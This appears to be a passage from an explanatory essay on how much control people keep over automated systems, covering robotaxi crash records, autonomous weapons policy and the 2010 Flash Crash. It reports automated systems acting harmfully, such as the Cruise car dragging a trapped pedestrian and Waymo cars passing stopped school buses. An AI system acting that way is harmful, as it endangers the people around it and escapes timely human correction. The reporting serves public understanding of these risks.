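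Stopping in time is difficult at high speed, because a car at 62 mph must start braking fully about 48 metres before the obstacle. Low light is a weaker reason to wait, since that is when pedestrians most need the protection. The delay would cause fewer than 360 extra deaths in each of the two years, because new cars replace old ones gradually, but cars built to a lower standard in 2030 could still be on the road in 2045.

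### Who decides in a robotaxi

Emergency braking takes over for a second or two. A robotaxi, usually SAE level 4, picks the route and makes every steering, speed and lane decision throughout the trip, while the passenger chooses only the destination.

Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests for help from the cars but don't drive them, so they can't prevent a sudden crash. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica, California, ran into the road from between two cars, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later told the car to move to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

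The same article describes a mistake by a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The assistant was in the loop for that decision because the car waited for the answer, but staying stopped would probably have been safer.

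A level 4 car that can't continue has to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over or stopping in its lane. Remote staff can then suggest how to proceed, or someone can go out and drive it away. Stopping is safest for a single car on a quiet street, but a stationary robotaxi can block traffic or a fire engine.

Many cars can also get stuck at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped around the city. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

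### The Cruise crash

The most serious mistake by a robotaxi so far was to move again after a collision, with a pedestrian trapped underneath. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

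Engineers from the consultancy Exponent, who analysed the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. It then followed its rule for minor collisions, to clear the road. A camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

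Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but it was disastrous here because the software misidentified what had just happened and acted too quickly for remote staff to stop it. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay still after a similar crash.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

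### Waymo's crash record

A count of crashes would include the Cruise case as one serious injury but would not show that the car made the injury worse. Counts are still the best way to find out whether robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, and Waymo publishes the most data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

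Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the distance its cars have driven. It starts with police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it assumes that people fail to report 32% of them to the police.

The crash counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from those counts. The intervals allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for errors in the human benchmark.

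| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Differences this large can't be due to chance, so any serious doubt has to be about the benchmark. Even without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo would have had 74% fewer injury crashes.

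Location matters more. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco also accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expected from human drivers. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. If the San Francisco benchmark is too high, the overall figure overstates the reduction, but the Los Angeles result alone would still be a large improvement.

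The gain also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Front-to-rear crashes include those where another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which the software can do little to prevent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA, and its results are similar. It doesn't use mileage, so it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

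### Independent checks and criticism

Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers, but its own researchers wrote them. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the results. It quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who says outsiders should do more of this analysis but sees no obvious gap in the crash data that Waymo releases.

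The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers four cities and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), which is almost identical to Waymo's own figure. The institute still had to use Waymo's mileage data because the United States has no national requirement to report mileage. Most other companies publish little or none, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

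Another objection is that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than this average is not enough. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The average is the right benchmark for estimating the effect of replacing typical trips, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver would be safer in a robotaxi.

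The benchmark also includes old cars with few safety features. To address this, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers on deaths alone. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly three people would have died over the distance Waymo has driven. A total of one or five could easily differ from that by chance. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results may not carry over to winter driving in places like Minneapolis.

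### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American operator, with driverless rides in 13 or 15 metropolitan areas, depending on how they are counted. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are smaller competitors.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to fix the problem, and later resumed the service. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the car.

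California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted them on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, though its cars still carry passengers on city streets. It is continuing freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), so its freeway driving again has a person on the loop.

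The ban is consistent with the crash figures, which leave out freeways. The Burlingame incident would not have appeared in them anyway, because nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided. Most school-bus violations are missing for the same reason. A car can pass many buses illegally before a child steps out, and regulators have good reason to act before that happens.

On 9 November, NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's 2025 software update had stopped its cars from passing school buses, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations, and most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

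One advantage of a robotaxi fleet is that a company can correct a fault in thousands of cars at once with a software update. But a fault that remains can affect every car, whereas three human drivers would be unlikely to misread the same road closure independently.

Tesla began carrying passengers in its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

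Federal brake rules are still written for cars with drivers. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars with no manual controls, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* explains. One argument for the change is that a passenger could press the pedal by accident or at the wrong moment. But passengers sometimes see that something is wrong. A couple whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May told CBS News that they thought they were going to die. A button for requesting that the car pull over would be a compromise, although the software would still have to find a safe place to stop.

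### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes, and some conclude that automation could prevent nearly all of them. The figure comes from an NHTSA survey of 5,470 US crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators recorded one "critical reason" for each crash, usually the last failure before the crash. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases, and to the vehicle, the surroundings and unknown factors in about 2% each.

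NHTSA said the critical reason for a crash is not necessarily its cause and does not assign fault. Suppose a driver with worn tyres takes a badly signposted bend too fast in the rain and slides off the road. The investigator records the driver's speed as the critical reason, but better tyres, a clearer sign or a safer bend might also have prevented the crash. Attributing the critical reason to drivers in a large share of crashes therefore doesn't mean other remedies would achieve little.

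The survey also counted only the crashes that people failed to avoid. Software has to handle all the situations that people handle well, and it can make new kinds of mistake, as the Cruise car did. US drivers have about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 300,000 miles. A car that never made a human error but caused one crash of its own every 300,000 miles would be no safer than a human driver.

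In 2020, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used the same survey to estimate what automation might prevent. They attributed about 24% of the crashes to drivers failing to see or notice a hazard, and 10% to drivers who were incapacitated, for example by alcohol or sleep. Software that has better sensors than a human driver and isn't impaired by fatigue or alcohol could plausibly avoid this third of crashes. Many of the others involved choices such as speeding, so software would prevent them only if its designers put safety ahead of a quicker journey.

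Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is similar to the old figure only by coincidence. Waymo's figure compares crash rates on city streets in five areas, while the survey classified the last failure in crashes across the country. Waymo's figure is much better evidence about automation because it includes crashes that the software caused. Waymo's cars are designed to obey the speed limit, which may be one reason they have done better than the one-third estimate.

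## Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Nobody picks the particular vehicle, radar or person it hits, but people still choose what type of target it may attack, in what area, from what moment and for how long.

### What a person still chooses

These choices largely determine how much harm the software's errors can do. Suppose a commander sends a group of weapons to destroy tanks, and their software mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. If the weapons examine every vehicle in the area and attack every match:

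expected wrong attacks = civilian vehicles examined × 0.01

The figures in the table are invented. Each square kilometre starts with two civilian vehicles, and traffic brings in another 30% of that number every hour.

| Area | Duration | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 3 hours | 380 | 3.8 |
| 100 km² | 10 minutes | 210 | 2.1 |
| 10 km² | 3 hours | 38 | 0.38 |
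| **10 km²** | **10 minutes** | **21** | **0.21** |

The software is the same in every row, but the loosest limits lead to 18 times as many wrong attacks as the tightest.

The type of target affects the error rate. An air-defence radar transmits a distinctive signal, while a farmer carrying a shovel can look much like a soldier carrying a rifle. The moment of activation also matters, because a commander's knowledge goes out of date. A commander who has just watched a road on video knows roughly who is on it, but three hours later can only guess.

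### Phalanx

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. Its radar detects approaching objects, and its computer classifies them as threats or non-threats based on their speed and course. In automatic mode, the gun then aims, fires up to 75 rounds a second and corrects its aim by tracking both the target and its own bullets. The crew can stop it or switch it to a mode in which they must approve each engagement.

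A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres, roughly the gun's effective range, in five seconds. A person has little chance to check the computer's judgement in that time. The crew is formally on the loop, but its most important decision is whether to switch on automatic mode.

People can be harmed if a crew activates an automatic weapon too early or doesn't activate it at all. In 1987 the USS Stark's Phalanx was on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down a US Navy aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach. The timing of that order was one of the few things a person still controlled.

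### Harpy

The Israeli company IAI developed Harpy, a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead, to destroy air-defence radars. A crew programs the search area and the types of radar signal to look for, then launches the aircraft from a lorry. Harpy circles until it detects a matching signal, then dives at the source. If the radar switches off in time, Harpy can break off its dive and go on searching.

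In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, compares Harpy with an ordinary anti-radar missile. The missile flies for less than five minutes, so its user has to know roughly where the radar is. Harpy can search for about two and a half hours, long enough to cover more than 460 kilometres at 185 km/h, so it can look for a radar that nobody has located.

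Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so Harpy may seldom mistake a civilian object for its target. But its sensor can't detect people near the radar. If a mobile radar is parked beside a block of flats, Harpy can still attack it, and no operator is watching to call off the dive. IAI's later Harop has a camera and a radio link so that an operator can choose the target or abort the attack.

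Azerbaijan's use of Harop against Armenian forces is well documented. Much less public evidence exists about Harpy in combat, and most of its performance figures come from IAI.

### Drones that continue after jamming

In Ukraine, pilots steer many small attack drones by live video. Jamming often cuts the link near the target, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. Some drones therefore have terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks that part of the image and steers the drone towards it even if the link fails.

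At 100 km/h, a drone takes 18 seconds to fly the last 500 metres. If a civilian approaches the target during those seconds, a pilot without a link to the drone can't call off the attack. The software might also lose the target behind smoke and follow a similar object instead.

A person has nevertheless chosen the individual target, so this is not an autonomous weapon as defined above. Guided missiles that soldiers have used for decades also fly on to a chosen target without further help. A drone that searches for a new target after losing its link would be an autonomous weapon.

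| Limit | Phalanx | Harpy | Drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Anything approaching like a missile | Radars with a matching signal | **One object chosen by the pilot** |
| Area | A few kilometres around the ship | Up to hundreds of kilometres of flight | Usually the last stretch of the flight |
| Duration | Seconds per attack, though the mode can stay on for hours | Hours | Seconds |
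| Activation | When the crew selects automatic mode | Launch | When the pilot marks the target |
| Power to stop it | Yes, but with very little time | None | None once the link fails |

According to *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. Terminal guidance is well past the prototype stage. In 2025 the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits.

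The effectiveness of automatic guidance is less certain. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 study for the think tank CSIS, reported that it raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need about seven drones per hit without the guidance and between one and two with it. The study drew on interviews, and nobody has published a controlled trial. If the figures are roughly right, jamming and cost are enough to explain the demand for automatic guidance, even if information overload plays no part.

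Evidence that drones have chosen their own targets in combat is weaker still. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had done so on a small scale, but nobody independently confirmed it. Two other claims concern only what drones are able to do. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link. Activists say that some forces have already deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently, though not widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

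### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The US military expects to go further. In April 2026 it approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what its forces attack. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg obtained a copy and described it in an article that NDTV carried.

A new chapter on the future describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. It adds that US forces may have to go further and adopt "completely autonomous systems", with people out of the loop, because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI.

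The main reason the military gives for using AI is speed, as it expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The second reason is volume, because according to the doctrine, software can analyse far more intelligence than people can.

The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. It says staff must avoid depending too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

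The Pentagon told Bloomberg that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement describes present practice and the chapter is about the future, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but "always" is a poor guide to the Pentagon's plans. The statement is also hard to reconcile with Phalanx's automatic mode, unless the Pentagon doesn't count Phalanx's software as AI or its engagements as critical operational decisions.

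A doctrine is not an order to build or use a particular weapon. The Joint Staff attributed the changes to a multiyear process that included exercises and wargames. Bloomberg could not establish whether the changes reflected lessons from the Iran war.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does.

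The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level of human judgement can vary with the weapon, the circumstances and between functions of the same weapon. It also distinguished human judgement about using force from manual control of the weapon. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic mode because a missile attack is likely has exercised judgement, even though nobody approves the individual shots. Campaigners want the stronger standard of meaningful human control.

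The flexible wording is practical because different weapons may need different rules. Requiring approval for every shot would make Phalanx useless against a fast missile, while a rule loose enough for Phalanx could be far too loose for a weapon that targets people in a city. But wording that covers both weapons does little by itself to restrain a commander.

The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or seek further instructions. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Weapons are exempt from this review if they attack only targets an operator has selected, or if they defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack under an operator's supervision. A senior official can also waive the review in urgent cases.

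In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days, or by early September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The US military is reorganising around these weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and an internal memo sets a target for it to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Tan argues that the Pentagon's existing definitions of autonomous weapons need to be updated rather than replaced (2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*).

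Officials do not always closely follow the Pentagon's existing guidelines on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations, four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

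Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which lacks the force of a directive. Still, the office that helps staff apply them had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

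Anthropic, the maker of Claude, supplies AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. In early 2026 it refused to drop the limits in its terms on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that current AI was not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and he wanted people to make the final decision to use force. He accepted that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable.

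The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes and objected to a company dictating the terms of military decisions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work.

Both sides said they wanted people involved, but they disagreed about who should be able to require it. US law and Directive 3000.09 do not ban autonomous weapons, so "all lawful purposes" could include them if the Pentagon changed its plans, while a contractual limit would still apply. The Pentagon also has a reasonable concern, because a military that relies on software in combat can't easily renegotiate its use with the supplier during an operation.

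The June 2026 memorandum took the Pentagon's side on this point by barring companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Anthropic was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (The Vanguard USA).

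### Speed and precision

Phalanx is good evidence that some attacks leave no time for approval. This supports automatic defence against something already in the air much more than it supports automatic attack, because a commander who wants to destroy a depot can usually choose when to strike. Even in air defence, a little time can be valuable. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, and waiting might have saved the aircraft.

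Supporters of autonomy reply that a side whose drones need human approval to attack could lose them to an enemy whose drones attack as soon as they find a target. This gives both sides an equally strong reason to automate. Once both have done so, neither has gained much of an advantage, and a false alarm could set off an exchange of attacks before anyone understands what has happened. An agreement to keep people in control would avoid this race only if each side could trust the other to comply, and compliance is difficult to verify because the same drone can run different software.

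Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could be more precise than soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry, and may fire early to save their own lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot has no need to protect itself and could hold its fire until the target was more certain. He hopes to avoid errors like that of the USS Vincennes crew, who overrode a correct identification under stress and shot down an airliner.

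A weapon can hit the point it was aimed at and still hit the wrong target. The missiles that destroyed the school in Minab landed where they were aimed, but a database had wrongly listed the school as a target. A weapon that identifies targets by itself must do so reliably in smoke, in bad weather and against camouflage, and militaries have published very little evidence of that. The precision argument remains unproven for any particular weapon until independent tests show that the weapon makes fewer wrong attacks than trained people do in the same conditions.

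### Predictability, dignity and accountability

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objects that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable. Someone who launches a weapon to search for targets doesn't know exactly what it will attack, or when and where, whereas a soldier who fires a bullet knows roughly where it will go.

One reply is that people are unpredictable too, and that engineers can test software thousands of times. Testing works best for a narrow task. Phalanx looks for fast objects approaching over open sea, so engineers can reproduce many of the situations it will meet. A weapon searching a town will meet situations that nobody tested, and an enemy who learns how it recognises targets will try to deceive it. Tight limits on where the weapon operates and for how long reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it.

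Some critics argue that autonomous weapons would violate human dignity even if the software never made a mistake. In their view, killing someone because sensor data matches a profile treats that person as an object, since nobody has considered whether the person should die. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant".

Critics of this argument point out that soldiers who fire artillery rarely consider their victims individually either, and that people in a war zone may care more about surviving than about how an attacker makes decisions. If an autonomous weapon reliably killed fewer civilians, banning it to protect dignity would lead to more civilian deaths. Defenders can answer that the indifference already present in war doesn't justify building more of it into weapons. Experiments can't settle this disagreement. Still, the dignity argument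 is a strong reason to treat weapons that target people differently from Phalanx, since shooting at missiles doesn't raise the same objection.

A more practical problem is deciding who is accountable when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. The commander may not have foreseen the attack, the operator did not select the target, and the programmer did not intend the error. The military replies that commanders are responsible whatever tools they use. That settles who must answer within the chain of command, but criminal liability is harder to establish because war crimes generally require some form of intent or knowledge. A commander who sent a well-tested weapon into an apparently empty area might not be guilty of any crime. One who let it search a crowded city for hours would have a much weaker defence. Records of the limits set on a weapon's area and duration could therefore help investigators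 assign blame.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the talks expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

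Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in November 2026. Most states supported binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

The United States preferred something closer to guidelines, arguing that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. Russia, India and Turkey supported that position, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The US position has some force, since those laws forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. But they don't specify how long a weapon may search for a target, or whether anyone must be able to stop it.

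*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened during the week. The original plan was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, diplomats were discussing a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording. By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

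Løvold's account appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of it rests on what delegates said in the corridors. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the account's central point, that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". He expected the next round to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can regulate.

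A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiations immediately. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Phalanx could probably stay in use under such rules. Harpy targets radars rather than people, but the rules would probably limit where and how long it could search.

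Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Similarly, after talks under the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, a group of states negotiated a separate treaty. Most of the world joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those countries could still influence what other armies buy, but it would not bind the militaries with the most resources to build such weapons.

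## What control and responsibility people keep

Proposals to limit autonomous weapons assume that people can still decide what machines are allowed to do. The strongest opposing claim comes from Demetis and Lee (2018), who argue in *When Humans Using the IT Artifact Becomes IT Using the Human Artifact* that people once shaped technology and used it as a tool, but that technology now shapes and uses people.

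### The claim that technology uses people

Demetis and Lee, who study information systems, base their argument on systems theory, which examines how connected parts behave as a whole. In a 2017 conference paper with the same title, they start from the principle that a whole can behave in ways that none of its parts does alone. They add that every system exchanges information with an environment outside it.

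In one example, two Amazon sellers priced a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, with software that responded to the other seller's price. One program kept its price just below its rival's, and the other kept its price about 27% above. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, enough to turn $100 into more than $23 million in 52 rounds. The book reached $23,698,655.93, and ten days passed before anyone stepped in. Both rules were reasonable on their own, and neither seller had chosen the result.

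Demetis and Lee treat the interacting programs as the system and the sellers as part of its environment. The sellers supply its inputs and react to its outputs. Sellers who avoid such software risk losing business to those who use it, so its use spreads. As more programs interact, people find the system harder to follow and rely on still more software to manage it.

Demetis and Lee argue that a designer may control one algorithm but not what happens when thousands of them respond to one another. Their main evidence is the Flash Crash of 2010. They are replying to the objection that an algorithm's decisions are just human decisions made in advance, because people write the algorithms.

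### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US financial markets collapsed and largely recovered in about 36 minutes. Five days later, Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told Congress that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had dropped to 9.16% below the previous day's close (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*). More than half of that fall took place in five minutes. The index then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half.

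Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the records of individual trades. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. (An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.) The company could have entered the orders by hand, but it used an algorithm with a simple rule:

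contracts to sell per minute = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

The rule did not factor in price or time. Selling more when volume rises can make sense, because heavy trading often means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, volume rose partly because other software was selling too. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling aggressively. The fund company's algorithm responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

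For example, if 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 900 in the next. Volume during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. At 80,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm would try to sell 7,200.

By 2:45:28 p.m., the price of the E-Mini had fallen 5.1%, and buy orders were below 1% of their morning level. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The algorithm kept selling as the price rose, stopping at 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

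Some individual shares fared much worse. In their official report, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) counted over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% above or below those of moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. Schapiro thought the penny trades were probably due to "stub quotes", placeholder offers that market makers never expect anyone to accept. When the other buyers withdrew, orders to sell at the best available price were matched with these placeholders.

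Demetis and Lee quote Schapiro's remark that automated systems follow their coded logic regardless of outcome, and that human involvement would probably have prevented the trades at absurd prices. They apply her remark to the whole crash, but she was discussing stub quotes. A broker would surely have questioned an order to sell a $40 share for a penny, but might still have sold in a falling market.

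People have also failed in crashes that were too fast for them to handle. Demetis and Lee themselves mention that in 1987, when the US market fell by more than 22%, some brokers stopped answering their phones to avoid taking customers' orders to sell. The authorities responded by making it easier for computers to do the brokers' work.

### What people still controlled

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Demetis and Lee point out that investigators found no bug in any single algorithm, and they attribute the crash to interactions between algorithms. That explanation fits the few minutes of the crash, but people had several kinds of control before and after it.

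| Kind of control | How people used it | Its limits that day |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The fund company chose a selling rule | It could not know how other firms' software would respond |
| Thresholds | Exchanges had set the fall that would halt the whole market | After 2:30 p.m. only a 20% fall would have halted trading, and the Dow fell about 9% |
| Shutdown | The Chicago exchange had installed an automatic pause | It covered futures, and many shares went on falling |
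| Appeal | Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades | Less extreme losses stood |
| Audit | Regulators reconstructed the trading | They finished nearly five months later |

Design was the easiest of these. A rule that stopped selling after a 2% fall would have broken the link between rising volume and faster selling, and people could have written it without understanding the whole market.

Exchanges reversed some of the crash's damage on appeal. That evening, they agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last earlier price. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $17 did not. The decision covered nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010).

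The audit was slow because markets had processed more than 17 million share trades between 2 and 3 p.m. The final report came out on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The audit still led to changes. Regulators approved trial pauses for individual shares in June 2010 and, in May 2012, a system that blocks trades outside a moving price band, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains.

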